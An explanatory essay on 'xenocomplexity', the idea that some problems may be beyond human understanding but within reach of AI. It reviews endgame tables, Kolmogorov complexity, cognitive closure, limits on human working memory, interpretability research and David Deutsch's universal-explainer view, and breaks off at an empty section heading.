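# Xenocomplexity: problems too complex for humans to understand, and whether AI can solve them

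## What xenocomplexity means

Xenocomplexity is complexity whose structure people cannot grasp or put into words, though another kind of mind might, such as an artificial intelligence (AI) or, in principle, an extraterrestrial. Philosophers have long argued over whether human thought has such limits. The question now matters in practice because AI systems produce proofs, predictions and designs that work before anyone can explain why.

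David Manheim, who researches the risks of advanced AI, has questioned whether the idea of achievements inaccessible to human minds is even coherent. Chess suggests it may not be. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, plays far better than any person, yet strong players can mostly follow its games. Manheim found music a harder case. A superintelligent composer might write a brilliantly structured piece that every human listener hears as static, and the listeners could not tell whether it was a work of genius or nonsense. Manheim was unsure whether achievements of this kind exist.

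The essayist Gwern Branwen replied with the example of chess endgame tables. An endgame table lists every possible position with only a few pieces left on the board, and the result of perfect play from each. A computer builds it backwards, starting from all the checkmates. It marks the positions from which one move reaches a checkmate, then the positions in which every available move leads to one of those, and repeats this until it finds no new positions. These tables now cover every position with seven pieces or fewer, and some of the wins in them take more than 500 moves. A grandmaster who plays through one of the longest wins sees pieces moving with no visible plan. The moves are certainly right, but nobody can explain them except by saying that the search produced them. Branwen thought there was probably no further explanation for any mind to find, just as there is no reason why the billionth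 digit of pi is the digit it is.

Manheim objected that the tables record an exhaustive search, which takes no great intelligence. The interesting case would be an important field in which a machine understood a solution and people could not. Another participant suggested that there may be an elegant way of looking at these endings, but that no program has yet been good enough at teaching to convey it. Both objections are fair. The example shows that perfect play can exist without any human explanation, but leaves open whether an explanation exists. This matters for the definition because a xenocomplex problem must have a structure that some mind could grasp, and a table with no structure beyond its entries would not qualify.

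### Where the word comes from

The prefix "xeno-" comes from the Greek for "stranger". Freitas, in *Xenology Home Page*, traces its use for the study of extraterrestrial life to Robert Heinlein's science fiction novel *The Star Beast* (1954), and credits the related word "xenologist" to a story by L. Sprague de Camp.

The term "xenocomplex" has no established literature. Its earliest known use is in a blog post about AI in medicine, published by SeeReason (2021), which may be a copy of something older. The unnamed writer writes as an employee of Phase Genomics, which had a product to recommend, software that uses deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on examples) to find mutations in the human genome.

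The post defines xenocomplex problems in two different ways. It first describes them as so difficult that people struggle to solve or even fully state them, and later as "fundamentally too complex for humans to comprehend". Only the first definition allows that people could eventually solve such a problem.

The examples in the post support only the weaker definition. One of them is AlphaFold, the Google program that in 2020 far outdid every earlier method of predicting the shapes of proteins. But researchers could already describe that problem clearly enough to hold a competition on it every two years. AlphaFold's higher score also doesn't show that a person could never learn why its predictions hold. The post says only that protein folding "may very well be" xenocomplex.

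Other writers have described similar ideas under other names. In *The Legibility Problem* (2026), Matthew Carter describes a risk that AI systems will express scientific knowledge in concepts that do not map onto human ones. Carter distinguishes this from the better-known difficulty of seeing what goes on inside a neural network, since a person might understand a network's results without understanding its workings, or the reverse. Carter also treats legibility as a matter of degree, and gives the example of the diabetes drug metformin, which millions of people have taken over some 70 years although pharmacologists still do not fully know how it works. Hardly anyone would call metformin xenocomplex for that reason. Science is full of things that nobody has explained yet, and the term is useful only if we reserve it for those that are more resistant to explanation.

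### Finding, checking and understanding

Much of the confusion in this area comes from failing to distinguish between finding an answer, checking it, and understanding it. Understanding an answer here means knowing why it holds, well enough to explain it and use it in new cases. The three differ even in a small arithmetic problem, such as finding which two smaller whole numbers multiply to make 8,051.

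The number 8,051 is the product of two primes, 83 and 97. Someone who tries the primes in order will fail 22 times before reaching 83. Someone who guesses 83 has found a factor without checking it or knowing why it works. A third person, who had no part in the search, can confirm the answer in half a minute by multiplying 83 by 97 on paper, but still could not say why 8,051 splits this way.

The number 8,051 is 49 less than 8,100, so it equals 90² − 7². Any difference of two squares a² − b² equals (a − b)(a + b), so 8,051 is (90 − 7)(90 + 7), or 83 × 97. A pupil who follows this understands the answer without having found it. The pupil may not have checked it either, if a teacher said that 8,051 equals 90² − 7² and the pupil took it on trust. If the teacher had misread the number, the pupil would still understand the algebra, but the answer would be wrong. A new case tests understanding.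 Given 9,991, the pupil can see that it is 100² − 3² and write down 97 × 103, while someone who had only multiplied 83 by 97 to check the first answer would have to start again.

The same separation appears in more consequential work. The economics newsletter Noahpinion recounts how an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about systems of polynomials that had been open for 87 years, and how the mathematician Terence Tao then turned to AI for help in understanding the solution. SeeReason describes another case in protein design, where a laboratory can make and test a protein designed by a neural network, and use it if it works, whether or not anybody knows why the design is good. These cases show that people can use an answer before they understand it, but not that understanding is out of reach.

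Articulation is a further step, which means stating a structure in words, formulas or diagrams that another person can follow. People can often do a task well, such as recognising a face, without being able to articulate how they do it. If inability to articulate were enough, much ordinary human skill would count as xenocomplex. The stronger and more interesting claim is that no person could articulate the structure, and that people could not follow the explanation if another mind gave it.

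### How a problem can outrun people

Length is the easiest obstacle to explain. A person can read perhaps a few hundred million words in a lifetime, so no one can read an argument longer than that, even if each line is easy. People can sometimes get around this by dividing the text among several readers or finding a shorter version. According to 72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026), a Russian account of a book excerpt in *MIT Technology Review*, the physicist Mario Krenn expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand. Krenn calls this a dystopia for science, but thinks tools that break the solutions into manageable fragments could remedy it.

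Breaking a problem into parts works less well when many variables affect one another at once, because separating the variables removes their interactions. The mathematician Warren Weaver, who directed the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences programme, gave the classic account of this difficulty in his 1948 essay "Science and Complexity". He sorted scientific problems by how many variables they contain and how those variables are related.

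Simple problems have two variables, or at most a handful. Physics before 1900 dealt largely with these, such as how the pressure of a gas depends on its volume. Problems of disorganized complexity have an enormous number of variables, each behaving erratically on its own. Nobody can follow one molecule in a gas through its collisions, or say when a particular policyholder will die, but averages over millions of molecules or policyholders are steady, so statistics works very well on these problems. Problems of organized complexity fall between the two. They have too many variables for a simple formula, and the variables are too closely connected for averaging to work. Weaver's examples include what makes an evening primrose open when it does and what the price of wheat depends on.

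Weaver thought that science would need about 50 years to learn to deal with organized complexity, and he placed some of his hope in the new electronic computers. The idea that complexity is a single scientific concept that can be defined became popular only in the late 1980s, according to Wolfram Science's *History [of complexity definitions]*. Most of the examples in SeeReason's post, from proteins to the genetics of cancer, belong to Weaver's middle region. A neural network can take in thousands of connected variables together, which a person cannot do. But Weaver also cautions against reading too much into the number of variables. A gas has far more of them than a primrose, yet physicists understand gases quite well because they found the quantities (temperature, pressure, entropy) that make most of the detail irrelevant. Nobody had the concept of entropy before the nineteenth century,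 so when a problem seems to have too many variables today, people may lack the right concept for it.

Missing concepts are in one respect the most serious of these obstacles, because more reading time and more assistants don't help. Philosophers use the term "cognitive closure" for the extreme case, in which a mind cannot form the concepts a problem requires, however long it tries. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, argues that a superintelligent AI would probably have options that people could not have imagined and that human concepts fit awkwardly at best. Conitzer admits that no human author can give a direct example of such an option. The lack of examples is therefore not evidence against the claim, but support for it has to come from elsewhere, such as comparison with other animals or arguments about how minds work.

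### When no short description exists

The last obstacle is that a thing may have no description shorter than itself. Mathematicians have made this idea exact. The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the size of the shortest program that reproduces it. Ben Goertzel credits Andrei Kolmogorov, Gregory Chaitin and Ray Solomonoff with inventing the measure simultaneously. For a string of digits *x* and a general-purpose computer *U*,

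K(x) = the length of the shortest program p such that U(p) = x.

Switching programming languages changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates from one language to the other.

Compare these two strings:

01010101010101010101010101010101

11010001101110100101100001110010

The upper string is "01" written sixteen times. If it continued this way for a million digits, the one-line instruction "print '01' half a million times" would still describe it. The lower string looks like a record of coin tosses. A million real coin tosses would almost certainly have no such short description, and a program to print them would have to contain the whole list. This is because there are 2ⁿ strings of *n* binary digits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than *n* − 10 digits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand can be printed by a program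 more than ten digits shorter than the string itself.

A thing that takes longer to describe is not necessarily harder to understand. In *Complexity Measures* (1999), the statistician Cosma Shalizi points out that random strings have the greatest Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest description, so the measure picks out randomness and has little to do with how complicated something is. *Towards Complex Artificial Life* (2018) finds it of limited use for measuring artificial organisms for the same reason. A powerful enough mind could memorise the results of a million coin tosses, and there would be nothing further for it to understand.

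No algorithm can calculate K for every string. As Shalizi explains, this follows from the undecidability of the halting problem, which means that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Anyone can prove that a string has a short description by producing one, but failing to find one proves very little. For example, the first million digits of pi look random, but a few lines of code can print them.

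This partly answers Manheim's question about the music. A listener who hears static cannot conclude that the piece has no structure. To test for structure without relying on musical taste, Branwen proposed checking whether some other program can predict or compress the apparent static. If it can, the piece has structure, even if no human can hear it. So the idea of structure that one system can use and a person cannot perceive is at least coherent. The test doesn't show whether a patient person could learn to perceive it.

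The endgame tables fill terabytes of storage, but their description length is small, because the rules of chess and the backward search fit into a modest program. That program takes a long time to run. Shalizi also mentions a measure for this, Charles Bennett's "logical depth", which is the running time of the shortest program. Branwen's comparison with pi therefore holds up well. A second comparison in the same reply, with a number called Chaitin's omega, fits less well, because the digits of omega have no appreciably shorter description. A chess ending follows from a few simple rules, but there may still be no way to get from the rules to the moves that a person could understand.

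### Three positions

Some writers, including Conitzer and Carter, think there are probably structures that a more capable mind could grasp but people could not. Others hold that people can understand anything that can be explained, given time and a good enough explanation. The physicist David Deutsch is the best-known defender of this view. Horgan, in *What Is It Like to Be a Superintelligent Machine?*, summarizes it, without quite accepting it, as the belief that knowledge has no bounds and no problem is insoluble. A third group expects that no mind will solve the hardest problems, and Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, points to computationally irreducible processes, whose outcomes nobody can find faster than by running them step by step.

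These views differ on the 500-move chess win. If xenocomplexity is real, a stronger mind might see a plan in the moves that no grandmaster could ever follow. Deutsch's view implies that if there is a plan, a good enough teacher could explain it. On Wolfram's view, there may be no plan.

They disagree most sharply over three questions. One is whether chaos, the behaviour of systems in which tiny differences grow exponentially, belongs to the world or to the observer. SeeReason suggests that the label may reflect human limits more than the phenomena themselves, while AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that some of the unpredictability would remain for any intelligence.

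Another question is whether incomprehensibility lasts. Krenn hopes for tools that cut solutions into fragments, which assumes that much of it is temporary. Carter also wants systems built to explain findings to people, but expects AI to change scientific concepts faster than researchers can keep up. People might then understand each result eventually and still fall further behind.

The remaining question is how far to trust an answer that nobody understands. SeeReason argues that a doctor who reviews such a diagnosis may at best approve it without adding anything, and at worst may overrule ten correct decisions for every mistake caught. The ratio is only an illustration, and the same post accepts that diagnostic systems must first be shown to be accurate, like any other test. Trust is easier to justify in chess. As Carter observes, players trust their engines because the engines are unquestionably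 better, and a game ends with a result that everyone can see. A patient who takes preventive treatment and never develops heart failure will not find out whether the system was right.

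## The case that some problems exceed human understanding

The simplest argument for xenocomplexity is that every other animal seems to have limits on what it can understand, and human brains evolved too, so it would be surprising if we had none. A rat, for example, can learn to run a maze but not to do arithmetic. In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn developed this argument into a specific claim, that humans cannot understand how the brain produces consciousness.

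### Minds that cannot form the right concept

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, McGinn introduces the idea of cognitive closure by comparing species. A rat may be unable to grasp things that a monkey can, and monkeys presumably cannot grasp the concept of an electron, yet electrons exist. So if something were beyond human understanding, it would not have to be supernatural, or even complicated.

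McGinn draws on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between problems, which human minds can in principle solve, and mysteries, which systematically elude them. A mystery can still be a question that people know how to ask. McGinn imagines a creature whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. It could notice that ice melts and wonder why, but it could never explain the melting because it could never form the idea of atoms.

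Closure means that no amount of teaching would help, just as none helps the rat. It is easily confused with ordinary ignorance, which is a weaker claim. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that people in the 11th century would not have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a good way to cool a house. But they lacked facts, and a bright student with a good teacher could have learned fairly quickly that a gas cools as it expands.

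McGinn argues for closure about consciousness by elimination. He holds that some natural property of the brain must account for consciousness, since the alternative is a miracle, and that people could look for it through introspection or by observing the brain. Introspection shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. Observation shows cells and currents laid out in space, and no spatial arrangement seems to explain why anybody feels pain. Scientists often infer things they cannot observe, such as molecules, but McGinn thinks inference fails here too. He argues that they formed the idea of a molecule by imagining much smaller versions of ordinary objects, and that explaining physical observations only ever requires more physical concepts. Nobody needs consciousness to explain why a neuron fires, so he concludes that studying neurons will never lead anyone to whatever explains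 consciousness.

The step about inference is the weakest. Physicists use concepts, such as the quantum state of a particle, that are not small versions of anything they have seen. McGinn also concedes that our mathematical concepts do not seem to come from perception or introspection. If people can already form some concepts without this restriction, McGinn needs to explain why they couldn't form concepts about the brain in the same way. He suggests that a mind that formed all its concepts this way might solve the problem, but he does not show that a mind using a mixture of methods would fail.

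The philosopher John Locke made much the same argument about matter in the 17th century. He thought the senses limited people's ideas so tightly that no one would ever know what solidity ultimately is, and McGinn admits that Locke now looks wrong. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, argues that the closure thesis fits badly with intellectual history, and notes that McGinn acknowledges that it is an intuition rather than an argument. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, add that people may be able to know a theory that they never find intuitive.

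If McGinn is right, a cleverer mind would not necessarily do better. McGinn writes that our descendants could grow much larger frontal lobes and still be unable to solve the problem, as long as they formed their concepts as we do. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a review of McGinn in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Jerry Fodor summed this up as the possibility that we are "smart in the wrong way". McGinn separates relative closure, where some other mind could solve the problem, from absolute closure, where none could, and would not be surprised if consciousness were absolutely closed. Only relative closure counts as xenocomplexity. Present AI systems may not escape the limits of human concepts either, since language models learn from the writing of people who formed their concepts through perception and introspection.

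The argument also depends on peculiarities of consciousness, so it gives no reason to expect closure about cancer or the price of wheat. For those problems, only the comparison with animals supports the case. That comparison makes some human limits likely, but it can't show where they are, because rats can't pass unfinished calculations on to other rats, and we know of no species that has writing, mathematics and thousands of years of accumulated work and still fails.

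### How many variables people can handle together

In *How many variables can humans process?*, psychologists Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) directly measured one limit on human understanding, the number of variables a person can consider at once. This is difficult to test because people group things together without noticing. A press account of the study, *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), gives the example of a baker who thinks of creaming the butter, sugar and egg as a single step. The researchers needed unfamiliar problems that people could not break into parts, so they chose statistical interactions.

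Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose watering a plant adds 6 cm to its growth in the sun, but only 2 cm in the shade. Water and light then have a two-way interaction of 6 − 2 = 4 cm. If that interaction is 4 cm in clay but 1 cm in sand, then water, light and soil have a three-way interaction of 4 − 1 = 3 cm. A fourth variable, such as the variety of plant, might change the three-way interaction, and a fifth might change the resulting four-way interaction. If every variable has two settings, each new variable doubles the number of bars on a graph of the results, from four bars for two variables to 32 for five.

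The participants were 30 academics who were used to reading this kind of data. Each saw bar graphs of interactions between made-up variables and had to fill in the missing parts of a written description to match the graphs. The problems had between two and five variables. The researchers timed the participants and asked after each problem how confident they were.

Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions. On the five-way problems, the academics did no better than chance. Their comments included "I kept losing information" and "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". The researchers concluded that a structure of four variables is at the limit of what people can process. Similarly, the psychologist Nelson Cowan, in *The Magical Mystery Four*, estimates that the central store of working memory holds three to five meaningful items in young adults.

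This is good evidence about unaided thinking on unfamiliar material, though it comes from 30 people and one kind of task. The participants had graphs to look at, so a diagram does not remove the limit by itself. Written working helps more, because it turns one large comparison into many small ones. With a pencil, anyone can calculate a five-way interaction by subtracting the 32 bars in pairs, which leaves 16 numbers, then 8, 4, 2 and 1. That takes 31 subtractions, each involving only two numbers. But a person can do all of this correctly and still have little idea what the final number means, so notes help people find and check an answer more than they help them understand it.

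The right concept can also help with understanding. Imagine a hallway light with a switch at each of five doors, wired so that flipping any switch changes the light. Someone who knows the positions of only four switches can only guess whether the light is on. On a bar graph, this would be a pure five-way interaction. Yet it is easy to understand, because the light is on exactly when an odd number of switches are up, and the same rule would work for five hundred switches.

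Halford underestimated how much people can understand by using concepts. Mathematicians routinely do geometry in five dimensions, yet in *How much information is too much information?* (University of Queensland, 2005), he said that people could not understand a five-dimensional world. Applying Pythagoras's theorem repeatedly shows that the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 is √2, that of a cube is √3, and that of a five-dimensional cube is √5. Nobody can picture a five-dimensional cube, but people understand this result in the sense that they can explain why it holds and apply it to a cube of six dimensions.

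The limit on variables would produce xenocomplexity only if many variables interacted in a way that no human concept could summarise but that had a structure another mind could grasp. Suppose a plant's growth depended on 30 genes, each with two forms, and every combination had its own unrelated effect. The full table would have 2³⁰ entries, just over a billion, but no structure, so it would not be xenocomplex. The hallway light is the opposite extreme. Xenocomplex problems would have to lie between the two, and the experiment can't show whether any exist.

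### What the formal arguments prove

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tries to prove in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that advanced AI systems will be unable to explain some of their decisions accurately, and that people will not understand some of the explanations they do give.

One of the arguments compares minds with automata, the abstract machines that computer scientists rank by the patterns they can recognise. The weakest are finite automata, which have a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. No finite automaton can check whether brackets balance, as they do in ((())), if they may be nested to any depth. For example, an automaton with 100 states may have read any number of opening brackets from 0 to 100. That makes 101 cases, so at least two of them, say 40 brackets and 70 brackets,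 must leave it in the same state. If 40 closing brackets follow, the brackets balance in the first case but not in the second, yet the automaton must give the same answer in both because it is in the same state. A stronger machine with unlimited scrap paper can do the task by making a mark for every opening bracket and crossing one out for every closing bracket.

Yampolskiy suggests that people will fail to comprehend a superintelligence much as the weaker automata fail at the tasks of the stronger ones. The result about brackets is true, but people can extend their memory with scrap paper. A superintelligent machine would also have a finite memory, so strictly speaking neither people nor the machine would be the stronger kind of automaton. Yampolskiy accepts this, and says that people belong to the same class as such machines "given infinite time". The remaining difference is in memory and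 speed. Yampolskiy contrasts the seven or so items in human short-term memory, a higher figure than Cowan's, with a machine that could remember a trillion. That difference may matter a great deal in practice, but the theorems about automata don't show that it does. Recognising a pattern is also different from understanding it, since anyone can understand what it means for a million brackets to balance, even though hardly anyone could check them in their head.

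A second argument is that a human brain has a finite number of states, while some possible minds have far more. By the same reasoning as with the brackets, a human mind cannot have a separate state for each state of the larger one, and Yampolskiy concludes that people could never fully understand such a mind. But understanding something rarely requires a separate mental state for each of its states. An ordinary 128-gigabyte memory card holds about a trillion bits, so it has far more possible states than a brain's 86 billion neurons would have if each were simply on or off. A more realistic count for the brain would be higher, but a warehouse full of memory cards would exceed that too, and it would be no harder to understand than one card. The argument works only if the larger mind also has no general principles that would let us ignore most of its states.

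Yampolskiy's more practical example is a bank whose neural network considers 100 facts about a mortgage applicant. The bank could report all 100 facts and every weight in the network, which would not help the applicant. Or it could cite the two most important facts and omit the other 98, which also affected the decision. Yampolskiy infers that no explanation worth having can be both accurate and understandable, and supports this with the result that some strings have no description shorter than themselves. But a trained network's decisions are not random strings, and only research on the particular network can show how much people can shorten a description of them. Yampolskiy's standard of accuracy is also too strict. The usual explanation of a solar eclipse omits the mountains on the Moon, which slightly alter the edge of the shadow, yet people who learn it still understand eclipses.

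Yampolskiy also treats decisions as mathematical conjectures and explanations as proofs. The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, so Yampolskiy argues that some decisions must have no explanation. But a truth that one system cannot prove may be provable in a stronger one. And the record of a program's run proves that the program makes a given decision, though the separate claim that the decision was right might lack a proof. Yampolskiy grants that translating a decision into a conjecture need not preserve what the decision was about, so there is little reason to think that the unprovable truths would correspond to any decision that people care about.

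Others have tried to apply Gödel's theorem to human minds directly, including Gödel in a 1951 lecture. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (Charlesworth, 2019) explains why this does not work. Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, because ordinary logic can derive every statement, true or false, from a single contradiction. Real people contradict themselves, and they do not reason only by formal rules. Charlesworth cites experiments in which a third of the participants misjudged a magnitude by roughly 30,000%.

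Charlesworth has proved a different result, the comprehensibility theorem, which allows for reasoners who make mistakes. It concerns halting problems, which ask whether a particular program ever stops. Many famous questions in mathematics can be put in this form. For example, a program of fewer than two dozen lines can search for numbers that violate Fermat's Last Theorem. Proving the theorem means proving that this program never stops, and mathematicians took more than 350 years to do it. Charlesworth (2014), in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, summarises the result roughly as follows: if an agent can prove certain facts about how correctly a piece of software solves halting problems, then the agent can also prove that the software lacks the agent's ability to solve them.

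A simplified version of the argument assumes more than Charlesworth does. Suppose that some software sometimes prints "never stops" when given a program's code, and that Alice has proved that it is right whenever it does. Alice writes a new program that runs the software on the new program's own code. The new program stops if the software prints "never stops", and otherwise runs for ever. If the software did print "never stops", the program would stop and the software would be wrong, which contradicts Alice's proof. So the software does not print it for this program. Alice has therefore proved that the program never stops, which the software cannot report.

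It follows that if some software could solve every halting problem that Alice can, as a perfect simulation of Alice would, then Alice could not prove those facts about it. The same limit applies to an AI system and a simulation of itself. To conclude from this that nobody can understand themselves requires another premise, and Charlesworth uses the computer scientist Donald Knuth's claim that a person does not really understand something until they have expressed it as an algorithm. This claim is doubtful, since plenty of people understand why the sky is blue without having programmed it. In the 2014 article, Charlesworth dropped the word "understand" from the theorem to make it clearer.

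Yampolskiy cites the theorem as support, arguing that a system that does not comprehend itself could not explain itself. But the theorem rules out only a general proof about a program's answers, and a doctor can explain a diagnosis without a theory of the doctor's own brain. The theorem does fit xenocomplexity in one respect, because it allows a stronger mind to prove the facts about the simulation of Alice that Alice cannot prove. So there may well be truths about people that another mind could prove and they could not. But these would be truths about how an enormous program answers contrived questions, and they seem unlikely to hinder medicine or physics.

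### Concepts that only a machine uses

A more direct approach is to look inside existing machines for concepts that people lack. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) propose doing this with large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. They call a distinction that a model represents and uses, but for which people have no adequate concept, a "xeno-representation". This is a stronger idea than a machine being cleverer than people, having odd goals or thinking of something no person would have, because people might understand all of those once someone described them.

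The paper begins with a counting argument. A property is any set of possible states of the activity inside a model, for example all those in which the model is about to refuse a request. Every written description is a finite string of symbols, so in principle one could put all possible descriptions in a numbered list. If there are infinitely many states, Cantor's theorem shows that no numbered list can include every set of them. There are therefore more properties than descriptions, so some properties have no description.

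Real networks store their numbers with limited precision, so they have finitely many states. Pierucci and colleagues accept that every property then has a description, and that the question becomes how long the description is. A toy network of ten neurons, each either on or off, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, a number with 309 digits. An alphabet of 30 characters allows only about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ descriptions of up to 100 characters, so almost all the properties need longer ones.

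However, this counting shows only that models have room for xeno-representations. Ten light switches give the same figures, and nobody thinks they contain meanings beyond human understanding. Nearly all the properties counted are arbitrary collections of states, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge. They count something as a representation only if the model reliably tracks it and uses it, and they say that whether trained models contain xeno-representations is an empirical question.

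It is useful to distinguish between locating a representation inside an AI model and interpreting it. Researchers have located a representation when they can detect it repeatedly and change it with predictable effects, and they have interpreted it when they can say what it stands for. Often they can do both. In one case, they found a pattern of activity connected with refusing requests. The model refused much less when they removed the pattern and more when they added it.

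Researchers might also find a representation they could not interpret. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that activates on a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that avoids the expected ending, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. A person might call all of these broken expectations, but the model might be using a more exact relation between them that nobody has a word for.

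To find real examples, they would look for a structure that appears in many contexts, that changes the model's behaviour in a specific way when researchers alter it, and that no label consistently fits. Most existing methods cannot do this because they start with a concept a person has chosen, such as truthfulness, and search the model for it. This criticism is fair, and it means that the familiar concepts researchers have found inside models so far are weak evidence against alien ones.

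The requirement about labels is much harder to apply than the others, because failing to find a label does not show that none exists, just as failing to compress a string does not show that it is random. Even without a label, a researcher who knows what activates a feature, what it resembles and what it causes already understands a good deal about it. Physicists know the electron largely through its effects, and they gave it a name and developed a theory of it. If people did the same with a xeno-representation, it would become a human concept. Supporting the strong claim would require a representation that people still could not understand after a serious attempt to learn it, and Pierucci and colleagues do not report one.

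### Theories with billions of parameters

Even a theory that used only familiar concepts might be too large for anyone to take in. Sean Linehan defends this possibility in an essay excerpted in Conffab's *Billion-Parameter Theories* (2026). The great theories of physics are short, as in F = ma or E = mc², and Linehan thinks this wrongly led scientists to expect short theories of everything else. Researchers on complex systems later found general patterns, such as power laws, in which small events are common and huge ones rare. These patterns describe in general terms what will happen, but not how to intervene.

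Linehan argues that a large neural network can be the missing theory. A language model is far smaller than all human language use, but it predicts that use well enough to count as a theory of it. The smallest adequate theory of an economy may likewise need billions of parameters, the numbers a network adjusts during training. Reading a billion parameters at one per second, without sleeping, would take almost 32 years. Linehan does expect people to understand the simpler design of a network that can learn such theories, and compares that design to the good explanations David Deutsch values.

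*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) makes the stronger claim that people cannot write down rules for everything a language model does. Cheng reasons that such rules would amount to an expert system, the type of hand-written program that dominated AI in the 1980s, and that expert systems are much weaker than language models, so the rules cannot exist. But this shows only that the expert systems people actually wrote were weaker. A language model runs on a digital computer, and its code and parameters are already a complete set of rules. Yampolskiy points out that one could turn any neural network into an enormous tree of "if" statements, which people could read but not understand. The obstacle is then the size of the rules, as Linehan's argument implies.

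Critics of Linehan's essay replied that small models capture most of what matters. A model that treats the atmosphere as two layers, with carbon dioxide and the feedback from water vapour, gives much the same first estimate of global warming as huge climate simulations. One can invent a system that nothing shorter than its own program describes exactly. Even then, one could get a rough but usable theory by sorting the system's states into a few groups and measuring how often it moves between them.

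I think this reply succeeds for some questions and fails for others.

The two-layer model does not represent geography, so predicting whether the rains will fail for a farmer in Kenya requires a larger model.

It is difficult to say how much larger, because the size of a trained network is a poor guide to the size of the smallest theory. A network trained on falling objects might use a million parameters to reproduce a law with a single constant. A network's size gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest description. Researchers have also found small networks inside large ones that perform about as well as the whole, so at least some of a large network's parameters are often unnecessary.

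Economies are also hard to model because people, unlike the atmosphere, respond to forecasts. If a trusted model predicts that a share price will rise next week, traders will buy today, and next week's rise may never come. The investor George Soros called this reflexivity. Linehan's account of complex systems allows for such feedback, but a model's past training data do not include how people behave after seeing its forecasts, and adding parameters does not supply that information. Critics added that poverty persists partly because some people profit from it, so a better theory might not end it.

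A more capable mind would still face these difficulties. If everyone believed a superintelligent forecaster, its forecasts would also change what people did, so it would have to find one that still came true after people acted on it. Some questions may have no such forecast.

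## The case that people can understand whatever can be explained

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the theory of quantum computing, accepts that some questions have no answer that anyone could work out. But in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he denies that another kind of mind could have an explanation that people cannot understand.

Deutsch means that people can understand anything that any mind, including an alien or artificial one, can explain. This is stronger than the trivial claim that people can understand whatever can be explained to people, and if he is right, nothing is xenocomplex.

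### Universal computers and universal explainers

The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond us, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, reproduces Deutsch's reply from the book. Deutsch argues that if a mind superior to ours is only faster and has more memory, people can catch up by using tools, and he quotes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." If the superior mind supposedly differs in a way that no tool could make up for, Deutsch thinks we might as well believe in the supernatural, since the same claim could be made about anything.

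In conversation with the writer Sam Harris (2016), in *Surviving the Cosmos*, he gave the reasoning behind this:

1. An explanation is a kind of information.
2. Physical objects can process information in only one basic way, which is computation of the kind Alan Turing described.
3. A universal computer can run any program, given enough memory and time, and the human brain is a universal computer.
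4. Any other mind is therefore running something that a brain could run too. It can differ from ours only in its memory, its speed and what it knows.
5. People can learn what they don't know, and they can add memory and speed with writing, colleagues, computers and perhaps one day brain implants.

Mathematicians have proved the part about universal computers. Turing imagined a machine that reads one symbol at a time and follows a table of rules, such as "if you are in state 3 and see a 1, erase it, move left and go to state 5". In 1936 he showed that a single machine can do what any of the others can do if it is given their tables. A person with a pencil and enough paper can also follow such a table, so people are universal in this sense. The claim that brains and all other physical objects can compute nothing more than this is a principle of physics, not a theorem, but no known process violates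 it.

Deutsch conjectures that people have a program for creating explanations and that this program has no built-in limit, which is what he means by calling them universal explainers. This claim about software is separate from whether people can carry out a program's steps, because a person can run a program without understanding it. Someone who spent decades doing a language model's sums by hand could work out its next word and still have no idea why that word came out. In the book, Deutsch guesses that every true AI would also be a universal explainer, and allows that there may be other levels of universality.

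Deutsch's view of chimpanzees shows that his argument depends mostly on this claim about software. He told Harris that very fine surgery could probably give a chimpanzee's brain the knowledge it needs to think like a person. If that counts as being able to understand, then chimpanzees can understand quantum theory too, and Rees's comparison fails. But this is not very reassuring, because most of us would say that people could not understand an alien's physics if they needed similar surgery to follow it. Deutsch's argument therefore requires that people already have the right software.

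The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, asked how this fits with the differences in people's abilities. More than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level on a literacy survey and struggle with tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch said that even they could learn quantum computing. He thought faulty brain hardware could not affect so many people, and compared them to his relatives, who had never wanted to speak other languages but learned them quickly when they had to emigrate. Patel replied that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of 0.8. Deutsch suggested that some unknown feature the twins share might lead adults to treat them alike.

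Deutsch can attribute any failure to learn to culture, upbringing or lack of interest, so it is hard to see what result would count against his theory. He accepts that no experiment could refute it, and regards it as philosophical. He defends it by saying that people who propose limits on understanding never explain why those limits exist. That is a good reply to anyone who argues for limits only from humility, but it doesn't show that there are no limits.

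### Minds with tools and colleagues

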